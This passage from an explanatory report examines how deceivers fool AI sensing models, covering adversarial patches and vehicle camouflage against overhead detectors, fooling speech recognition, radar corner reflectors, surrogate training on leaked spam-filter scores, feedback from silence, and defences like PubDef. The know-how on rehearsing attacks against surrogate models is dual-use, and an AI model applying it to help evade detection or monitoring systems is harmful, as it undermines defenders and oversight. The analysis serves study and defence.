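Each row covers only 55 to 68 images, but the drop is far too large to be chance. Viewing angle mattered almost as much. Across all heights, the pattern succeeded 29 percent of the time from within 10 degrees of directly overhead and never from more than 60 degrees. Time of day mattered less, with success rates between 11 and 17 percent.

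Some of an attack's apparent success has nothing to do with the pattern. Shrestha and colleagues also tested their computed pattern on four object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find and name it. The pattern beat an ordinary decal of the same size by at most 2.6 percentage points. Simply having something stuck on the roof, whatever its pattern, caused between half and nine tenths of the failures.

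The team then printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles, and photographed them from distances equivalent to a drone 20 to 50 metres up. The decal failed in all 21 pictures. In simulation it had succeeded about 12 percent of the time, and a decal with that success rate would still fail in all 21 pictures about one time in fifteen. The test is too small to show that the simulation was wrong, and the team makes no claim about full-size vehicles outdoors.

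### When the deceiver controls the file

The loss is much smaller if the attacker can alter the picture after the camera has taken it. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf used full access to an object detector to compute one faint overlay for video of military vehicles. The overlay changed no pixel value by more than 8 out of 255. A version designed on vehicles 1,500 metres away typically cut the detector's score by more than 95 percent at other ranges between 1,000 and 4,500 metres. Distance does not blur an overlay added afterwards, but the attacker needs access to the camera or its data stream to add it.

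A forger who posts a photograph online or plants a document is in nearly as good a position, without breaking into anything. He chooses every pixel, and only the website's processing can change the file before the agency copies it. The tests on commercial models showed that JPEG compression does not always stop an attack. The forger can also rehearse this step by posting a harmless picture on the same website, downloading it, and seeing what changed.

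Zhang and colleagues at RAND found the same contrast with sound. They altered a recording of the words "we plan on retreating" so that a speech-recognition program transcribed it as "continue forward", while a listener heard no difference. Such a recording could be made to fool the program every time when supplied as a file, with about a minute of computing for each second of sound. When they played it into a microphone and sent it by radio, noise made the attack fail. A later attack called FAKEBOB succeeded 70 to 100 percent of the time over the air, but Zhang and colleagues note that such tests usually take place in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. For now, fooling software with a recording posted online is much easier than fooling it with a live radio call.

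### A Jeep under a drone

The RAND team also tested printed patches outdoors. They drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with dense foliage and open desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They fixed some patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They had the weights of all three object detectors, so the patches did not even have to transfer to a model they had no access to.

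In computer tests, the patches cut the models' scores to nearly zero. Outdoors, they worked only up to about 100 feet. At that height, the models still misjudged where the Jeep was and sometimes marked it as two objects. Higher up, the patches failed because their pattern was no longer clear in the camera images.

Zhang and colleagues inferred that hiding something from a distant sensor would take patches at least the size of football fields. With the same camera, a patch one metre wide that works from 100 feet would have to be 250 metres wide to look the same from 25,000 feet. However, surveillance aircraft carry better lenses than hobby drones, and a lens that shows the vehicle more clearly also shows the patch more clearly, so the football-field figure is a rough estimate rather than a measured limit.

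The basic obstacle remains even with a better lens, because a vehicle is still recognisable at image sizes where the pattern on its roof has blurred. Zhang and colleagues recommend that an agency shrink its own images to several sizes and run a suitable model on each, and they think a patch is extremely unlikely to work at every size. They also conclude that a patch large enough to have an effect suits only targets that seldom move.

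### One detection every 3.3 seconds

The RAND team also calculated how often a model would detect a moving vehicle if a patch hid it in 99 percent of video frames. At 30 frames a second, the model would detect it once every 3.3 seconds on average, which the team considers enough for a good tracking program to follow the vehicle.

Zhang and colleagues note that the calculation holds only if errors on successive frames are independent. They probably aren't, since two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same picture. Van Lier and colleagues trained their object detector on only every fifteenth video frame because the ones in between added nothing new. If only one frame in 15 gives the model an independent chance to detect the vehicle, the average wait rises from 3.3 seconds to 50. In the extreme case, a patch works from every direction except one. Over 100 minutes of video,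 the model might miss the vehicle for 99 minutes and detect it for one unbroken minute.

An agency also has to tell a real detection from a false alarm, and a single hit among 100 frames looks like a false alarm. If the tracking program waits for three hits in a row, independent errors would trigger it only about once every nine hours. Under that rule, the agency is better off if the errors come in clusters.

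The conclusion about moving vehicles is stronger than the calculation suggests, because none of the outdoor tests described here came close to a 99 percent success rate. A drone that circles a truck also keeps changing its angle, and eventually reaches one from which the patch fails. The argument doesn't apply to an agency that relies on satellite photographs, however, because if a satellite takes one picture as it passes, the deceiver has to fool the model only once.

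### Reflectors against radar

Ordinary paint does not help against radar, but a corner reflector is a cheap way to interfere with it. The reflector consists of three metal plates at right angles, which return the signal to its source and show up as a bright spot. The RAND team calculated the effect of reflectors one foot wide and added it digitally to radar images of military vehicles.

Their model scored 57 out of 100 on the unaltered images. With a reflector in the centre of each vehicle, the score fell to 32. Reflectors scattered at random over the scene left it at 57, so the placement mattered. The team then retrained the model on images with reflectors, and its score recovered to 56.

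This suggests that a reflector works only until the agency notices it and retrains. The recovery may be optimistic, because the retrained model faced the same size of reflector in the same position. Zhang and colleagues expect that a large enough reflector, or several together, could hide a vehicle completely, but they did not test this, and the experiment did not put real reflectors on real vehicles. They also note that bright spots attract attention, and an agency that sees a cluster of them can send an aircraft with a camera.

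### Newer tests from above

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, got patches to work from higher up than the RAND team did. They laid printed sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on car roofs, or printed strips around the cars, and filmed from a ten-storey building and from a drone about 60 metres up. They had full access to the object detector. On average, its confidence score for the vehicles fell to between 20 and 75 percent of normal.

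A model can be less confident about a car and still report it. Suppose a model normally gives a car a score of 0.9 and reports everything above 0.25. If the score falls to 20 percent of normal, it is 0.18 and the model misses the car. If it falls to 34 percent of normal, it is 0.31 and the model still reports the car. Woo and Lee do not give a miss rate for the street.

In Woo and Lee's tests, a deceiver who had rehearsed only on the computer would have chosen the worse method for the street. On the computer, strips around the car worked best, cutting confidence by 86 percent, compared with 73 percent for a sheet on the roof. On the street, the sheet did better. They suggest that this is because the sheet moves with the car, while the strips depend on exact positioning.

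In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) in Xi'an printed a computed pattern on matte film, wrapped an entire Peugeot 307 in it, and photographed the car outdoors before and after. They had designed the pattern on an older model, YOLOv3, and then tested it on other public models, much as a deceiver with a surrogate model would. The paper has not been peer reviewed. The table shows the percentage of cars each model missed without the pattern and with it.

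| Model | Simulated car | 1:24 scale model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 29 → 60 | 32 → 20 | 4 → 17 |
| YOLOv8 | 29 → 63 | 40 → 47 | 5 → 10.5 |
| RT-DETR | 13 → 63 | 33 → 63 | 0 → 2.5 |

The effect was much smaller on the real car than in simulation, and the scale model predicted it no better. The pattern helped YOLOv5 find the scale model and doubled RT-DETR's misses, but on the real car it fooled YOLOv5 the most and RT-DETR hardly at all. Many "real-world" tests use toy-sized cars, so their results may not hold for full-sized ones. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), for example, tested its printed patterns on 1:24 models of an Audi.

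Two other models missed slightly fewer cars with the pattern than without it. That is probably noise, because a week passed between the two sets of photographs, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little. In evening light YOLOv5 missed only 8 percent of the wrapped cars. The pattern may also have been less effective because the team had computed it for a different car and had to stretch and crop it to fit the Peugeot, a problem that a deceiver designing for his own vehicle would avoid.

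Di and colleagues also took 26 pictures from a drone. In some of them, the models called the car a snowboard, a bottle or a mobile phone. Pictures from above show mostly the patterned roof, not the wheels and windows that made the car recognizable from the ground. The pattern may therefore work better against aircraft than against people on the street, but this remains a plausible guess because the team gives no success rate for these pictures.

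An army has to paint many vehicles, keep their windows clear and touch up the paint in the field. In *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024), Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory studied how much such requirements weaken patterns meant to hide vehicles from detection models. They compared patterns in two kinds of computer-generated overhead image, scoring each by the share of vehicles that the models missed because of it.

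An unrestricted pattern scored 96 percent in one kind of image and 70 percent in the other, more realistic kind. The most practical version, which used five colours in blocks of about 15 centimetres and left the windows free, scored 13 and 45 percent. Random blocks of colour over the whole vehicle scored 3 and 20 percent. The practical pattern was therefore better than random paint, but had much less of an advantage than the unrestricted one. None of these vehicles was real, and the tests on real vehicles suggest that actual results would be lower.

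The evidence for aircraft is thinner than for cars, although aircraft should be better candidates because they are larger and stand still for longer. *ColorFD* (2026) describes an attack meant to make aircraft disappear from overhead images and tests it on 100 public pictures that show 407 aircraft in total. Because the tests altered existing pictures, they left out the steps that weakened the patches on the Jeep and the Peugeot.

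A patch that hides an aircraft from one model can also reveal its position to another, a drawback that a miss rate does not measure. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten of In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for U.S. intelligence agencies, pasted ten published patches onto satellite images and trained a model to find the patches themselves. The model scored 0.999 out of 1, but it had seen the same ten patches in training, so it might miss a new design.

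### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In June 2026, pictures appeared of Russian military trucks with bold black-and-white stripes, on roads where Ukrainian drones were attacking supplies up to 200 kilometres behind the front. One of the drones, the American-made Hornet, reportedly costs $6,000. According to RFE/RL, the U.S.-funded broadcaster, an operator chooses an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone then steers itself to it. The stripes might therefore keep the AI from flagging a truck to the operator.

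Two specialists thought the paint could work. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy said a model learns to link colours and textures with labels, so a pattern missing from its training pictures would affect it. He said developers deliberately keep military models narrow so that a model trained on army buses does not flag school buses. A narrow model is safer for civilians but probably easier to confuse with paint. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the stripes push the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the pictures the model learned from.

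Humphreys also expected any one design to work only briefly. Ukraine would have to retrain its model on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, and the Russians could then change the paint. They may already have done so, since later pictures show a truck with black-and-white swirls. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that the Russians were constantly testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was constantly adapting, but gave no details.

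How long a deception works depends on how fast the defender notices it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and that distributing a software update takes hours. Noticing the deception can take much longer, because a model produces no alert when it misses a truck. The stripes are easier to discover, since anyone could see them in photographs online, and the defender can also use those photographs to train its model.

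Humphreys points out that a human watching the video easily sees through the disguise. The zebra stripes may even help an operator pick out military trucks, because civilian vehicles share these roads and ordinary delivery trucks aren't striped.

None of this shows that the paint reduced losses. The experts explained why it might work, but nobody quoted in these reports gave a figure for how many striped trucks the drones missed. Nothing in the reports indicates that anyone tried the stripes on a model first. The Russians may have done so, or they may have copied the dazzle paint on First World War warships, or painted some trucks and checked which ones came back.

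### Is ordinary concealment better?

If computed patterns lose so much of their effect outdoors, a deceiver may do better with a net, a shed or smoke, in line with the RAND study's conclusion. A net also hides a launcher from a human analyst, who would still spot it under a patch that fools only the model. Similarly, for radar, Zhang and colleagues see no sense in transmitting a signal that fools only AI when a transmitter might be able to hide the object from people as well.

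Their clearest measurements come from sound. They used a public model that identified the speaker in Mandarin Chinese recordings 82 percent of the time on average. A computed attack lowered this to 70 percent. Adding static lowered it to 56 percent, and reducing the sampling rate, which discards some of the recorded signal, lowered it to 32 percent. Reducing the rate by only a tenth was enough to seriously harm the model's accuracy, and a listener would not notice the change.

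The comparison is not quite fair to the computed attack, which its inventors designed to fool transcription, not speaker identification. The simple methods also left clearer traces. When the team plotted the recordings by their statistical properties, those with static or a lower sampling rate formed separate groups, while the computed ones were much harder to tell from the originals. An agency could notice that someone had tampered with a recording even if its software could not name the speaker. That matters a great deal to a deceiver who wants the agency to believe the recording, though perhaps not to one who only wants to stay anonymous.

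These results, like those for the phishing pages with cropped and blurred logos, are much stronger evidence against computed patterns than against rehearsal. Zhang and colleagues found that a lower sampling rate worked better than static by trying both on a model that anyone can download, and an opponent could run the same comparison in an afternoon. They also found the best places for radar reflectors by trying every position on a few images. In both cases the tool was ordinary, and testing on the model showed how best to use it.

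A deceiver can do the same with nets and paint. He can put six nets in turn on the same truck, photograph each from his own drone, run the pictures through several public models, and discard the nets under which every model still detects the truck. This avoids much of the gap between digital tests and the physical world, because the paint, light and lens are real. His models and camera still differ from the agency's models and sensor. The best net may also have won partly by luck, so photographing it again on another day would help check the result.

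The same method would improve the next stripes painted on trucks. Before repainting, the Russians could train a public model on pictures of the old stripes and check whether it recognises the new design. Ukraine could prepare by training its models on patterns that nobody has painted yet.

Decoys may gain the most from such tests, though this is inferred from the tests on hiding. Distance and poor light wipe out fine patterns but leave a vehicle's outline, and in several of Di's pictures the outline, wheels and windows were enough for the models to recognise the Peugeot. A decent dummy truck copies those features. A blurry picture from far away therefore hinders someone hiding a real truck with a computed pattern and helps someone displaying a fake one.

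## How can a deceiver tell whether the deception worked?

A deceiver cannot tell from tests on a surrogate alone whether it behaves like the opponent's software. If it doesn't, he will repeat the same mistake until he learns how the opponent handled something he sent. An attacker who queries a commercial service learns this from every answer, but a deceiver who faces an intelligence agency has to infer it from events.

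### Model, analyst, government

Suppose a deceiver puts a dummy launcher in a field and a satellite photographs it. An AI model checking the image either flags the dummy or misses it. If the model flags it, an analyst either thinks the launcher is real or recognizes it as a dummy. If the analyst thinks it is real, the government may strike it, move troops, protest or do nothing.

Outsiders usually see only what the government does. If it does nothing, the model may have missed the dummy, the analyst may have rejected it, or a general may have believed in it but had more urgent targets. The deceiver should give the dummy a more recognisable shape in the first case, add vehicle tracks and a crew in the second, and change nothing in the third.

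Under American doctrine, a deception has to make the opponent act. *JP 3-13.4*, the U.S. joint forces' publication on deception, tells planners to allow time for the opponent to collect, analyse and report information, for the opposing commander to react, and for their own reconnaissance to detect the reaction. The U.S. Army manual tells planners to decide beforehand what they will count as feedback, and lists exposure of their feedback channels among the risks.

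A commander can be satisfied when the enemy keeps its reserves in the wrong place, even without knowing why. Improving the surrogate model requires knowing why, so evidence that is enough for the commander may be useless for the next rehearsal.

### Intercepted orders in the Second World War

The Allies could often learn what German officers believed and ordered by reading their coded messages. *Second World War Deception* (Bacon, 1998), a staff-college study of six Allied deceptions, ranks this intelligence, known as ULTRA, second among the reasons they succeeded, after British control of the German spies in Britain. By the end of the war, codebreakers were reading 2,000 to 4,000 German messages a day.

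Decrypted German messages, known as ULTRA, let the Allies repair a deception while it was still running. On 9 June 1944, three days after the Normandy landings, Hitler ordered the Fifteenth Army to leave the Calais area and attack the beachhead. ULTRA revealed the order, and the Allies had a double agent report that an army group, which they had invented, was about to land at Calais. Hitler reversed the order on 11 June, and the Fifteenth Army stayed near Calais until 25 July.

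The codebreakers also helped when the Germans did not respond. At about the same time, the Royal Navy wanted to keep German submarines away from a landmark off southern Ireland that the submarines used to fix their position, but it had no ships free to lay mines. According to the NSA's *Spoofing the Subs* (2018), a double agent code-named TATE radioed his German handler that a drunken British officer had boasted of a new minefield there. The Germans did not react. Then a submarine sank in the area, and British interceptors were sure it had not radioed the cause, so TATE angrily claimed that the minefield had sunk it and threatened to give up spying because nobody listened to him.

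The handler promised action, but he might have done so only to keep a valued agent. A few days later, the British decoded an order banning German submarines from the area and knew the story had worked. The NSA's account relies partly on the autobiography of a man who helped run such deceptions, so some details may be embellished.

Haufler, a popular historian, writes that the handlers' questions often revealed what German leaders were thinking, and that the British used the handlers' responses to judge whether the Germans believed a story.

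In 1943 the Allies staged Operation Cockade, sham invasions of France and Norway. Troop movements alone would have been a poor guide to whether it worked. The Germans sent no ships or aircraft against the fake fleet off Boulogne and moved ten divisions out of France, so the deception looked like a complete failure. But Field Marshal von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, believed the Boulogne landing was real and was angry at losing the divisions. The Germans also came to believe that the Allies had 51 divisions in Britain, when they had 17, and this error helped the Normandy deception a year later.

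Troop movements can also make a deception look more successful than it was. The Germans kept 22 divisions in the Balkans during the preparations for Normandy, as the Allies had hoped, but Bacon points out that partisans in Yugoslavia and Greece were part of the reason.

A modern deceiver who intercepted an agency's reports would learn about the dummies it had found but not about the launchers it had missed. Someone who hides real equipment therefore gets less feedback than someone who displays dummies, even with very good spies.

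### The photograph shown in Delhi

A government sometimes deliberately gives a deceiver feedback by showing him what it has seen. In late 1995, American satellites photographed preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran in the Indian desert. Frank Wisner, the U.S. ambassador, showed a satellite photograph to the Indian prime minister's principal secretary and warned him against a test (Burr, 2013). According to Clark (2021), Indian officials had asked why Washington expected a test, and in response they were shown imagery of vehicles and test equipment being moved.

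In May 1998 India tested nuclear weapons at Pokhran and surprised American intelligence. Burr writes that the Indians had learned from 1995, and from earlier episodes, to conceal their preparations far better. Clark also says India learned from the imagery. At the time, an official told the Los Angeles Times (1998) only that some in the administration suspected it had.

India may have needed the photograph less than this suggests. An Indian account in The Week (2018) explains that anyone can calculate when a satellite will pass over a region, and says the main precautions were secrecy and minimal activity at the site. American mistakes also helped. *India able to evade satellites* (Diamond, 1998) reports that no analyst responsible for India was on alert on the Sunday night when the first clear signs appeared, because recent pictures had shown nothing unusual. The Congressional Research Service's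 *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* describes a widespread view that intelligence agencies should have watched more closely after Indian voters elected a government committed to nuclear weapons.

India learned from the photograph what the satellites could see and which activity had alarmed the analysts, but not how unsure the analysts were. In e-mails that Burr published, they puzzled over cables that seemed to change shape from one picture to the next and called the images "clear as mud". An Indian officer who had read those e-mails might have concluded that some of the activity was safe to repeat.

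It is also unclear what Washington gained. Rediff reported that Strobe Talbott, a former deputy secretary of state, suggested the United States had virtually compelled India not to test in 1995. Clark writes that India agreed to suspend its preparations. Burr thinks the prime minister had authorised preparations but was never going to test. If Burr is right, the Americans revealed what they could see to prevent a test that would not have happened.

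### A spam score in the returned mail

Proofpoint's commercial e-mail filter exposed its numerical scores, which are more direct evidence of a model's judgment than a satellite photograph. The filter could add a hidden line, or header, to a message with details of how likely it was to be spam. Normally only the recipient's side would see this. But if someone wrote to an address that did not exist, and the filter passed the message on anyway, the customer's mail server could send it back to the writer with the header attached.

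MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the entry for this flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, says that an attacker could collect the scores, train a copy of the filter on them, and use the copy to write messages that score well. The researchers called their project Proof Pudding. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* says they worked at the firm Silent Break Security and reports that their messages got past the live filter.

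Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) acknowledged the flaw in all versions of its e-mail protection product but rated its severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. The company said the copied score was an interim figure that the product did not use directly to block spam. It added that it updated its spam rules every five minutes and that most customers also used a newer engine with a separate, constantly changing model for each recipient. Proofpoint had an interest in playing the problem down, but these points are plausible. They suggest that the copy was a useful surrogate for one part of the filter but less useful for the whole.

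Nobody had designed the header as a feedback channel. Customers mostly used it to see scores in their other software, and Proofpoint said they could remove it without making the filter less effective. An intelligence agency could make a similar mistake if it released a picture or shared one with a partner without deleting the model's label and confidence score from the file. A few hundred such files would be far more useful to a deceiver than years of press statements, because each would contain both an input and the model's output.

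### What an official said about tyres

Officials also talk about their software in public, though usually in general terms. Schuyler Moore, then at U.S. Central Command, made the remark about tyres at a public event in September 2024, transcribed in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024). She called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" and argued that military users should be able to label new pictures and retrain a model themselves. If that takes six months, she said, the opponent will put something else on the wings the next day. Elsewhere in the discussion, she mentioned models that get an update "say, twice a year".

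A Russian officer at Engels could have learned from Moore's remarks that tyres confuse many vision models, but he could also have found that out by running a photo of a bomber through a few public ones. Moore didn't say whether tyres confused Central Command's own models or whether anyone had retrained those models since. Her point about slow updates may have been more useful to him, because a trick helps more if it keeps working for months. But she gave it as an illustration, not as a fact about a particular system.

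The Americans were also guessing about the purpose of the tyres. DefenseScoop quoted another official who said only that their "presumed" purpose was to defeat AI. Moore had a reason to be open, because Central Command was looking for companies that could supply easily retrained models, and she would have found it hard to recruit them without describing the problem. About 100 companies applied, and Central Command chose five.

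### What outsiders can see today

Few deceivers can read their opponent's messages as the Allies did. The table lists more ordinary channels and rates how informative each one is. The ratings are judgements, since nobody appears to have measured this.

| Channel | Usual delay | Ambiguity | What a deceiver can learn about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government publicly blames him for a fake | Weeks to years | Low: someone caught it | Little, unless the government publishes its evidence |
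| Sanctions | Months to years | High: they may punish other conduct | Almost nothing |
| Social media platform removes the fake | Hours to weeks | Medium: users may have complained | Something about the platform's software, little about the agency's |
| AI company's threat report | Weeks to months | Low for the cases it describes | Sometimes how the company found him |
| Strike on a decoy | Minutes to days | Low | That the model probably did not reject it |
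| No strike on a hidden target | None, but never conclusive | Very high | Almost nothing |
| Leak | Unpredictable | Medium: someone may have planted it | Possibly a great deal |
| Court filing | Months to years | Low | Supplier and contract terms, seldom results |

The slow channels are poorly suited to tracking software. By the time a government publishes an accusation, the agency may have replaced the model that processed the forgery, and the deceiver would be correcting his surrogate to match a system no longer in use. Contract documents can also be out of date by the time an outsider gets them, since he may have to sue for them, as The Intercept did.

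Strikes give the quickest feedback, and repeated use makes it clearer. The Russian army could send plain and striped trucks down the same road and count the losses. If it lost 10 of 100 plain trucks and 5 of 100 striped ones, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in six, even if the stripes made no difference. With 400 trucks of each kind and the same loss rates, the gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

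Even then, the army's results would reflect the whole attack and not only the model. A spokesman for Ukraine's Brave1 initiative told RFE/RL that a human always authorises drone strikes. A striped truck might survive because the software failed to flag it, the operator hesitated, or the convoy drove at night.

### How much is silence worth?

Most forgeries draw no public reaction. Suppose a deceiver thinks there is a 50 percent chance that his forgery fooled the opponent. He expects silence after 95 percent of successes, because a government that believes a forgery seldom mentions it, and after 70 percent of failures, because agencies usually keep quiet about the forgeries they catch.

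Out of 200 such forgeries, 100 succeed, and 95 of these are followed by silence. The other 100 fail, and 70 of these are followed by silence. That makes 165 silent cases, of which 95 are successes, so his estimate after silence is

95 / (95 + 70) = 58 percent

Silence has raised his confidence by only eight points. A public reaction would be much more informative, because it follows 5 successes and 30 failures, so his estimate would fall to 5 / 35, or 14 percent. But he would get a reaction in only 35 of the 200 cases.

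These percentages are invented, and the result depends mostly on how often the opponent keeps quiet about failures. The table varies only that figure.

| Silence after failures | Estimate after silence | Estimate after a reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 5% |
| 70% | 58% | 14% |
| 95% | 50% | 50% |

If an agency exposes nearly every fake it catches, a deceiver can infer from its silence that a fake probably went undetected. India may have benefited from this in 1998. Washington had protested with a satellite photograph in 1995, so when American visitors urged only general restraint in April 1998, Indian officials could reasonably infer that the satellites had found nothing this time, though no evidence shows that they did.

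Repeated silence from an opponent may be no more informative than a single silence. If a deceiver sends five similar forgeries that either all work or all fail, and each silence is independent evidence, five silences raise his estimate that the forgeries worked from 50 to 82 percent. But if the opponent has a policy of never commenting, the policy explains all five silences, and the deceiver's estimate should stay at 50 percent.

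His estimate also covers the whole deception. A forged order may succeed because the model misread it, or because a tired analyst overruled the model's warning. In the second case, a surrogate that had accepted the order as genuine would have been wrong about the model, but the deceiver would trust the surrogate more because the order succeeded.

### What the defender can do

Under *JP 3-13.4*, commanders who discover a deception can ignore it, expose it, exploit it, or eliminate the means behind it. According to the publication, ignoring it may be best if acknowledging it would reveal how they detected it and so help the opponent improve. An intelligence agency that detects a forgery faces the same dilemma, except that it may want to warn allies and the public.

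The agency can delay its response until it has retrained its model and changed its procedures, so that the deceiver gets feedback about a system no longer in use. In the meantime, an ally may receive the same forged document and believe it. The agency may also lose control of the timing. In December 1995 the State Department thought public statements about Pokhran would be counterproductive and preferred private pressure, including a request that Japan raise the matter with India. Five days after the first telegram that Burr reproduces, the story appeared in the New York Times, whose reporter had followed a lead from an expert outside the government.

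A second option is to be vague, as Brave1 was about Ukraine's response to Russian camouflage. That was enough for a news report, but a government that accuses another of forgery will face the question that Indian officials asked Wisner, and a vague answer will not persuade a doubtful ally. An agency can sometimes avoid this problem by publishing evidence that any reader could check, such as the original clip used to make a fake video, and keeping its detector's result secret. The deceiver will choose a more obscure clip next time, but he learns nothing about the detector.

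The agency can also send false signals. *JP 3-13.4* describes pretending to be deceived in order to surprise the deceiver later, and encouraging him to waste resources on a deception that has already been detected. This could also spoil his rehearsals. If the agency behaved as if a useless net had hidden a launcher, he would buy more of the nets and trust the surrogate that recommended them.

False signals require the most sacrifice from a defender. A careful deceiver gives little weight to a press statement, because anyone can issue one without giving anything up. The order that kept submarines out of 3,600 square miles of sea was convincing because it was secret and the Germans gave up something to obey it. To be equally convincing, a defender has to leave a real launcher alone or move real troops. A false public statement also misleads the defender's own citizens and allies, who may act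 on it and may doubt the next genuine warning. According to the Army manual, policy forbids deliberately deceiving anyone outside the enemy's military decision-making without further legal review.

Whether an agency should reveal that it has detected a deception depends on who else might believe it. A camouflage net is likely to mislead only the agency, so the agency can retrain its model and say nothing. A fake video of a president announcing a surrender will reach the public within minutes, so an immediate denial is worth more than any secret about the detector. The choice is harder when a forged document has reached both the agency and a few foreign governments. The agency can warn those governments privately, but each additional person who knows about the warning makes the forger more likely to hear of it.

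## Do secret or custom-trained models raise the attacker's costs?

An agency that stays quiet about its results gives a deceiver little to learn from. It can also hide the model itself, or train one that nobody else has. In published tests, keeping a model's weights secret is a poor defence on its own, because attacks prepared on other models still work on it. Training the model to resist such attacks helps much more, but that protection disappears if the weights leak.

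### Four things to hide

An agency can hide a model's weights, training data, and design, as well as how the software prepares each input and the score at which it flags an item.

| Secret | What the deceiver cannot do | What he can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the target at home or compute its gradients | Prepare on public models or train a surrogate |
| Training data | Train a surrogate on the same pictures, or look for gaps in them | Collect similar pictures |
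| Design | Copy the design in his surrogate | Prepare on several designs at once |
| Preparation and threshold | Reproduce exactly what the model receives, or know what score is low enough | Test under many kinds of cropping and blur, and aim for a very low score |

The weights matter most, since a deceiver who has them can rehearse on the target itself. They are also easier to guard than the design or the training data, according to RAND (2024), in a study of how AI companies can prevent theft of their models. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so a company has a better chance of noticing if someone copies them, and most uses of the model don't require anyone to read the whole file. The design is harder to guard because many engineers need to know it and can memorise it. Training data often come from public websites or commercial sellers, so the company doesn't fully control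 them.

The argument from size applies better to chatbots than to launcher detectors. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, takes up only about 100 megabytes. A small model may also have to run in the field, for instance on a drone that an opponent could shoot down and examine.

RAND points out that an agency gains nothing by guarding its copy of a downloaded model if it runs the model unchanged. The agency can still hide which public model it chose, but a deceiver can prepare a single picture using the ten most likely models together.

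Keeping the threshold secret takes the agency almost no effort and makes the deceiver's job a little harder, because he has to aim for a very low score and may not have a net that achieves one.

### A defence designed for this attacker

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest published test of a secret model against an attacker who rehearses on public ones. The attacker has the weights of every public model for the same task, but not the target's weights or training set. He can't train or adapt models, and he can't refine an attack through repeated queries, though he may submit a few altered pictures. The team argues that these limits suit security work such as malware detection, where a failed attack exposes the attacker at once.

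In ordinary adversarial training, developers prepare the altered pictures on the model they are training. It has to resist every small change, and it becomes noticeably worse at ordinary pictures. The PubDef method prepares the altered pictures on a few public models instead. Training then makes this sum as small as possible:

L(f(x), y) + Σ πᵢ L(f(xᵢ), y)

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, f the model and L the loss. Each xᵢ is the same picture after attack number i, and πᵢ is the importance the developer gives to that attack.

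Sitawarin and colleagues treat this as a game in which the attacker picks a public model and the defender prepares a response. In a small trial with four public models, they first trained four defended models, each against attacks from a different one. If the attacker chose the best mix of public models and the defender chose the best mix of defended ones, the defender could expect 73 percent accuracy. A single model trained on all four attacks scored between 90 and 96 percent against each.

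For the full test, they chose public models from four groups with different training. One group had ordinary training, and another was trained on corrupted images, such as noisy ones. The other two had adversarial training, one with a limit on the change to each pixel value and the other with a limit on the total size of the change. They used one model from each group for CIFAR-10, but could use only three groups for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

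They then attacked the finished model with all 264 combinations of 24 public source models and 11 methods, and recorded its accuracy under the most damaging one. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | ImageNet, ordinary pictures | ImageNet, worst attack | CIFAR-100, ordinary pictures | CIFAR-100, worst attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary pictures | CIFAR-10, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
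| No defence | 80 | 0 | 82 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| Best ordinary adversarial training | 63 | 36 | 69 | 33 | 85 | 69 |
| PubDef | 79 | 63 | 76 | 51 | 96 | 89 |

PubDef lowered ordinary accuracy on ImageNet by less than 2 percentage points, while conventional hardening lowered it by 17. The team estimates that PubDef needs about half as much computing, because the developer generates the attacks once and reuses them.

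Some of these comparisons probably overstate PubDef's advantage. The conventionally hardened models for ImageNet and CIFAR-100 were public, and the paper's first version, *Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models* (2023), lists both among the 24 models that supplied attacks. The team defines the target as never being one of the public models, but doesn't state whether it dropped the attacks made with the public copy of each hardened model when testing that model. If it kept them, the 36 and 33 percent come from white-box attacks, which PubDef did not face in this comparison. The CIFAR-10 list doesn't include the hardened model, so the 20-point gap there is the fairest measure.

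The undefended model's score of 0 on ImageNet may have the same cause, since the list includes an ordinary ResNet-50, the design the team used for PubDef. But the undefended model also scored 0 on CIFAR-10, where no ordinary model on the list has PubDef's design. So an attacker may not need an exact copy to reduce an undefended model's score to 0.

The worst of 264 attacks is also a severe test, because a deceiver without feedback can't know which combination will work best. Sitawarin and colleagues assume he does, since a few queries can identify a good surrogate, but an intelligence agency doesn't answer queries. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) gives averages from nine attacks and 181 models. When attackers used ordinary surrogates against ordinary targets, the targets' accuracy fell from 76 to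 43 percent on ImageNet and from 94 to 23 percent on CIFAR-10. An agency that relies on secret weights alone should therefore expect large losses of accuracy on average, and much larger ones if the deceiver chooses well or is lucky.

### How far the protection extends

PubDef's models trained against only three or four of the 264 attacks, but they resisted most of the others nearly as well. On ImageNet, accuracy was 71 percent against the attacks used in training and 63 percent against the strongest of the others. On the two CIFAR datasets, the gap was under 2 points. Sitawarin and colleagues infer that transferred attacks resemble one another more than researchers had expected, so training on a few can prepare a model for many.

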